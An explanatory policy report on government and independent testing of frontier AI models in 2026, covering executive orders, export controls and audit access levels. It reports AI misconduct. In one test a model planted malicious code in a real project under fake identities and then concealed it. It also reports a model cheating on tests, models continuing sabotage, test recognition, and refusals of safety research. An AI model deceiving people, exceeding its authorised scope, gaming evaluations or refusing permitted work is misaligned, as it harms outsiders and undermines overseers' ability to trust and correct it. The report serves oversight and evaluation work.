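By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is more than one a month since its founding, a respectable pace for an institute with about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. But the total appears to include evaluations done after release, so outsiders cannot tell how many came early enough to affect a launch.

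The announcement did not include the text of the agreements or a list of the models tested. It also left out how many days CAISI has to test a model, who chooses the version tested, whether a company can block publication of a result, and how either side can end the agreement.

Even this outline soon disappeared from CAISI's website. According to Gold, the White House asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. Officials later told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

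### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main decision, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence. The director decides after consulting other officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model is covered.

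The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI's agreements cover national-security risks in general.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they get the model early partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

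The order places the window before release to the trusted partners, which may be weeks before public release, though several press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum length, so a company that handed over its model for three days would still be taking part.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump planned to sign a version with the 90-day window on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the signed order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

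Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model therefore could not appeal under the order.

The order does not name CAISI. It has agencies consult the Commerce Secretary "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that an earlier draft lacked this wording. CAISI's staff could contribute through NIST, but the order gives them no task of their own. When Axios asked about this for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, a White House spokesperson said that numerous agencies were contributing to the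 president's AI agenda.

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that officials had been arguing for weeks about whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the security agencies. Some of its sources favoured the NSA, which already works with Commerce's CAISI. Others considered CAISI the only agency properly staffed for the work and expected the NSA's secrecy rules to complicate it.

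The NSA's double role is a weakness of the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is able to catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do defence work and don't rely on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

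A more basic problem, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the review has gaps if major developers decline to take part. They may decline because reviewers could ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and federal systems holding the answers would attract hackers.

### The confidential framework of August 2026

Under the order, the agencies had to turn this outline into a working framework by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the tests were final, but did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework (Forlini,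 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

What is known comes from people who attended or spoke to those who did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together these terms:

- the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, although officials had not clearly defined either condition;
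- companies may submit a model for up to 30 days and should send a version as close to launch-ready as possible;
- officials from several agencies carry out the review;
- the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

The results of testing a nearly finished model should still apply to what customers get, but testing this late leaves little time to fix anything. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25, the company must either postpone its planned launch or release the model with a quick repair.

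The limit on employees' access could matter more than the tests. A company that accepted it would have to give up some internal use of the unreleased model, though only during the review.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. This is a strange omission from a safety standpoint, because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. It also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will avoid models without what looks like government approval.

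In a letter of 9 September, published by ARI (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that the public needed a way to oversee a process that could restrict its access to powerful models. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies might help those companies capture their regulators, and said Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own laws. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that the framework was still secret.

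The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. Withholding the hacking tests is sensible, but that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking skills, and Fable 5, its public version. Commerce uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent them to chip companies about specific customers in China, as Just Security explains in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for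 Anthropic.

The letter did not formally ban Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company that checked every customer's nationality might have kept its domestic business.

The concern was that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, giving users access to hacking abilities Anthropic had meant to block. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, Kim reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

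Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. In Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm's attorneys found a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services but questioned several steps in the legal argument:

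- Commerce had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. Customers use these models remotely.
- A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks it.
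- The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the courts may never settle the question because the government soon lifted the controls. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Forlini reports that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

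The controls did not conflict with the text of the executive order. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section, not from using powers that Congress granted in other laws.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards a general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July.

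Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the customers. Gold writes that the White House asked OpenAI to release the model only to "government approved partners". OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials had a veto or only that they received a list. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step and objected that the government's approach was not sustainable.

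No published order required OpenAI to wait. But it agreed to the limit while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, and its lawyers would have known that Commerce could send a second letter.

### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, bases its claim on the combined effect of several developments, not on any single step that created a licence requirement. It argues that the government now sets the standards, helps decide who gets a model early and influences when the public gets it, while the treatment of Anthropic shows other companies what might happen if they refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly criticised a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

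Government contracts add to the pressure. TechTarget notes that taking part in the review may be an unofficial requirement for federal contractors. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute led some observers to suspect that the export controls were aimed at Anthropic in particular. A federal court later ordered the Pentagon to remove the supply-chain designation.

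The administration says companies take part by choice. It can cite section 3(c), and a White House spokesperson called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". When six companies signed the September accord on hiring auditors, the vice president again emphasised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Some in Washington also defend the informality, arguing that detailed rules might soon be out of date.

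The administration is right that the testing itself is voluntary. The government is not known to have punished a developer simply for withholding a model from CAISI or the NSA. The export controls followed a complaint about weak safeguards and ended in less than three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The critics have the better argument about release. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models, and OpenAI then delayed a launch because officials asked it to. These two episodes in one month give a developer good reason to ask officials before releasing a model that is skilled at hacking, although they don't prove that every later model needs permission.

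An ordinary licensing law would at least set out what standard companies had to meet, how long a decision could take and where they could appeal. Under the present arrangement, the government can delay a model without publishing any of this. Just Security suggests this is because Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

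### How the UK institute compares

The British government also founded its institute in 2023, as a research body within the science ministry, not a regulator. No statute gave it power to demand a model or delay a release. If a developer declines to share a model before release, the institute can negotiate, ask ministers to intervene, or wait and test the version sold to customers.

Gold reports that UK AISI has about 90 staff, three times as many as its American counterpart, CAISI, and a much larger budget. Many in the industry regard it as a world leader in testing, so developers may cooperate partly because its testers can find problems that their own staff missed.

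Developers have let the institute test models under conditions that ordinary customers do not get. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the institute's staff tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models then took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Testing is closer to voluntary in Britain than in the United States because most frontier developers are American. The US Commerce Department could disrupt Anthropic's business worldwide with one letter to its headquarters. British ministers have much less control over a company based in San Francisco, and the institute cannot easily threaten developers on their behalf.

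### One model from submission to release

Suppose an American developer has a closed model that is very good at hacking. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public two weeks later. The table shows how the June order and the reported August framework would apply to the model.

| Stage | What happens | Where the tester needs the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
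| January | The company asks whether the model meets the NSA's threshold | To learn about the model and measure it; the NSA then decides alone |
| From 30 January | The company hands over a nearly finished version | For any access, for the number of days up to 30, and for the choice of version |
| February | Officials run their tests | To remove safeguards, see internal records or limit employees' use of the model |
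| Late February | Officials reach a finding and may share it with the company | Not for the finding, but for any repair or delay |
| 1 March | Trusted partners receive the model | To influence the list of partners, which the two sides choose together |
| 15 March | The public receives the model | To postpone the release, unless Commerce uses export controls |
| After release | Testing continues | Only for special versions or internal information |

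The company's first decision, whether to ask about the model in January, affects all the later ones. If it doesn't ask, the NSA may not have enough information to classify the model, and the 30-day window never opens. CAISI might still get access under its separate agreement with the company, but that also depends on the company's cooperation.

A developer's consent matters less if the model's weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model without asking. CAISI has published an evaluation of one such model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. For a closed model, officials who had no access before 15 March would have to start with the public version. If they found something alarming, they could ask the company to withdraw the model or try another export-control letter, but customers would already be using it.

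## What have outside testers found, and what did companies do about it?

Outside testers have found flaws that developers then fixed, and one tester advised a developer not to release an early version of a model. No company is publicly known to have given up a release because of an outside finding. The most serious result so far came in July 2026, when a UK AISI test of hacking skills itself created a danger. The model being tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

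### Flaws that developers fixed

The American and British institutes published results from their first joint tests in late 2024, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests mostly compared new models with older ones. For example, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35 percent. The testers also got around Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. There is no public sign that either company changed its launch as a result.

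In 2025 the institutes concentrated more on flaws that a developer could repair. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attack combining them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found the flaws in the version already on sale. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported the same month that one weakness the institutes found had led it to restructure the filters that block help with biological weapons.

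In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived more than earlier models, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even to its own staff. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It reduced the problem with further training, released the finished model in May, and included Apollo's warning in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. No other published case comes as close to a tester stopping a release, but the version Apollo tested was unfinished and Anthropic would probably have kept training it anyway.

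### A withdrawal after release

An outside finding led the Commerce Department to issue an export-control order that took two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market in June 2026, after both had been released. The order cited national security without giving details, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted.

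CAISI's 2025 reports to OpenAI were more useful than an order without details, because OpenAI could reproduce the flaws and fix them within a day. A company that receives such an order has to guess what would satisfy the government.

### Results with no visible effect

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but could not produce a usable score. METR had access to the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

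The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This made its conclusion less independent than one based on its own score would have been. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI released the model to selected partners the same day. The government had asked for that limited launch, and there is no sign that METR's result influenced it. METR did not say in its post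 how many days it had for the work.

UK AISI obtained clearer numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Its post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a 73 percent success rate on expert hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. For its easier puzzles, UK AISI averaged ten runs for older models and five for recent ones, including Mythos Preview. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

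A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

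Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations when AISI published its scores, so the published scores did not cause that restriction, though AISI may have shared results privately beforehand. The scores gave outsiders a reason to take seriously Anthropic's warnings about the model, which some people had dismissed as marketing.

AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. In later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage, but when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as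 Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also refused far less often than the earlier Claude models. Anthropic may have acted on the earlier finding, or the newer models may have differed for other reasons.

### UK AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The July test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already available to customers with the filters on.

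In the worst run, AISI's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route to the data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. The model then noticed that a machine in the simulated network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that if it placed malicious code in a particular project, the machine would download it. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the test.

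Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the malicious code as a proposed improvement, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a person. An outside programmer opened some of the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 then created a second false identity to vouch for the code and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It kept pressing the maintainers until its token budget ran out. They never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

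Across the 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the task and were directed against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 1 of its 35 runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff isolated the machines within an hour. Until then, nobody had monitored the runs in real time. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

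AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to keep their activity off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. It had also been slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The faulty instructions explain some of the behaviour, but agents also went beyond the task in some runs where the instructions were correct. In the Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

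UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause left Britain without its most demanding cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designed tests. It has also asked METR to review the incident independently.

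Private evaluators have had similar accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and the models had been told so, but a configuration error left it connected. At AISI the connection was deliberate. In both cases, an outsider testing a dangerous skill with the safeguards off needs containment that works even if the model misbehaves.

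### How Anthropic changed its assessment

The incident changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5's behaviour. In its June system card, Anthropic had rated the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. In October, after studying all nine runs, the company called the model's conduct in the worst one "a severe form of dishonesty". It had never seen a model deceive real people in this way, in earlier incidents or in its own tests.

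Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's separate investigation both came out on 23 October. Both teams replayed the run with simulated replies in place of the real internet, and changed what the model had seen or written to see what would make it stop.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. In replays that started later in the attack, the model stopped 2 percent of the time without a warning and 5 percent of the time when the record showed that it was dealing with real programmers. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up "momentum".

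AISI's investigators intervened just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. At that point the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, a common way to keep a long task within the amount of text a model can handle. The investigators added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and had no part in the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

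After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every replay, so a tester who had only interviewed it would have been wrongly reassured. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as likely "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was itself an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly bad arguments the investigators found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some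 of its mistakes should have suggested that the maintainer was real.

The investigators suspect the cause was training that rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they don't have the information about Anthropic's training they would need to be sure. Anthropic's replays also have limits, because a Claude model produced many of the simulated replies and other AI models classified the results.

Anthropic pointed out that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately if AISI had left them on. That matters for the risk to ordinary customers, but less for models that a developer runs internally with fewer restrictions. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

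### Is the problem limited to one model?

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each model received a list of permitted targets and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the environment, so the tested models could not reach real systems. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

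| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had considered roughly comparable in June. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before it could finish an attack. Anthropic's rating also covered many kinds of behaviour, and a model can do well on a broad set of behavioural tests but badly on one that resembles long, frustrating work.

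GPT-5.5's result of zero attacks is less reassuring in light of its reasoning. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while the other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles and attack.

AISI had published a first version of the Astra result in September. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of 29 percent, based on five runs of each scenario with up to 200 turns per run. They also found that, in the ten scenarios where Astra misbehaved most, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the runs with unsanctioned actions from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

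In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs. Each time, the same automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. Better instructions and a proper answer to such requests would therefore prevent many attacks, but not all. OpenAI's filters were off during the test and would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed Astra's release in response.

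### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. If it treats its surroundings as simulated, it may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt, and the test then exaggerates the danger. This may explain part of Astra's result. A test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that testers are checking its conduct.

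Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of runs when it does not recognise a test and never attacks when it does. If it recognises 90 of 100 tests, testers should expect one attack in the remaining ten. They would report a rate of 1 percent, although the rate in real work would be 10 percent. Repeating the test a thousand times would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 1 percent rather than 10.

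AISI cannot rule out that something like this explains the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioural test in 2 percent of runs and, when asked afterwards, identified a test in 45 percent. The newer models raised the possibility much more often. In Anthropic's replays of the July run, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time, and the company suggests that better training may have contributed. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published figures are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

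Testers mostly detect this kind of recognition by reading the model's written reasoning. A model might recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case the 2 percent figure for Mythos 5 would be too low. The method may also become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

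METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and so would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the model's behaviour had actually improved.

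### Findings that stay private

The published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. CAISI, for example, no longer publishes its research, so outsiders can't tell whether its unpublished results are mostly unremarkable or alarming.

Companies influence which findings are published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Both sides understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The companies' 2025 accounts of their work with the two institutes have a similar weakness, because a developer has more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in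 a day than one it could not fix.

AISI's report on its own failed test is better evidence of openness, since it embarrassed the institute. But the maintainers and GitHub had seen part of the attack, so hiding it would have been difficult. Institutes may also prefer to publish striking results, which would make models look more dangerous than the full set of results would.

The record shows no cancelled releases, but it may be incomplete for the same reason. If a tester privately gave a company a harsh report and the company shelved the model, neither would have had to tell the public.

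## How much access does a checker need?

The access a checker needs depends on the claim. A single dangerous answer proves that a model can give dangerous answers, and a tester with an ordinary account may find one in an afternoon. Supporting a claim that the model won't give such answers, or that the company doesn't keep a version with weaker safeguards for its own staff, may take months, access to internal records, and some way of noticing what the company has left out.

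### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public interface | The product refused the dangerous requests that testers tried | What the model would do if someone got past its filters |
| Versions without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous skill even when it cooperates | Whether the product's safeguards work |
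| The model's reasoning text | The model wrote down no plan to cheat in the runs examined | Plans it did not write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Known internal signs of lying or hidden skill are absent | Deception that leaves other signs |
| Training records | Training did not reward a particular bad behaviour | Training runs missing from the records |
| Security arrangements | Testers' attacks on the company's systems failed | Attacks that nobody tried |
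| Governance papers | The company recorded the checks that its policy requires | Whether staff really made those checks |
| Staff interviews | Staff describe decisions in the same way as the papers | What nobody mentions |

Queries alone are weak evidence that a model is safe. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover everything users might type, so results depend on how well evaluators prompt the model. With grey-box access, evaluators can also see some of the model's internal states, use more kinds of automated attack, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data.

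Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's controls. Each calls for different evidence:

- Training did not encourage subversion. A checker needs the training records.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it. A checker needs the model.
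- The model never attempted it while the company used it internally. A checker needs logs of that use.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it. A checker needs the raw reasoning and the company's monitoring tools.

A test of the finished model mainly addresses the second claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

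Investigating an incident takes even more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Does it help to see inside the model?

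Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how far into the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size.

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so anyone with enough queries can measure it.

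In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers scored probes by how well they separated honest cases from dishonest ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Probes given every internal layer averaged roughly 0.7, because all the internal activity that leads to an output is much harder to fake than the output itself.

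The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single layer (0.92). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average.

These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who looks inside a frontier model for deception therefore cannot assume a detector that works on familiar lies will catch a new kind.

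Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain, for example by trading access for more queries or computing power. Their results support such a trade for measuring fairness, but not for catching a developer that manipulates the evidence. The results on manipulation come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

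Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate the audit rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the readiness dates are its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Scope | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Time and cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
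| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; reasoning text; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
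| AAL-3, high | Everything the company does | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or person | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

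AAL-1 has been called "the peak of current practices in AI" because only some very recent assessments had reached it. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, who cannot turn off the filters or compare unreleased versions. Under some standards in other fields, AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's word.

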